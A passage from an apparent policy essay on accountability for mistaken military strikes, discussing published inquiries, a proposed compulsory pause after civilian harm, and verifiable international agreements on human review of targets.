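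Published inquiries would help other commanders and the public learn from a bad strike. The United States released a version of its *Vincennes* inquiry within two months of the shootdown, which let outsiders later criticise the ship's displays. The Minab report was still unpublished nearly eight months after the strike. But witnesses may say less if their published words could end their careers. Civil aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from punishment, and armed forces often do the same for their own crashes. They could extend the practice to targeting mistakes, with a separate process for possible crimes.

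The article on a stop rule goes further, proposing a compulsory pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause would give commanders a reason to prevent mistakes, since hitting another school would halt their bombing for days. It would also give them a reason to deny that a strike was theirs, and give an enemy a reason to put civilians near targets. Pausing only strikes on fixed sites drawn from the same database as the mistaken strike would disrupt operations less while still preventing a repeat of the error.

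These measures would not reassure a foreign rival that can't see the audits. That would require agreements between governments on human control, and current standards are so loose, even among allies, that a staff that approved each target in ten seconds could claim to meet any of them. The Cove contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and notes that Australia did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control".

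A more useful agreement would specify things that governments can count. It might require two people to review any fixed target, set a maximum age for the evidence, and oblige each side to keep its logs. After a disputed strike, the parties could show an agreed third party the log for that target without giving access to the whole system. They could still falsify the log, and in the two-state game no such promise would hold if cutting review gave a large enough advantage. But if each government would rather keep review as long as the other does, even an imperfect log might give them enough confidence to do so.
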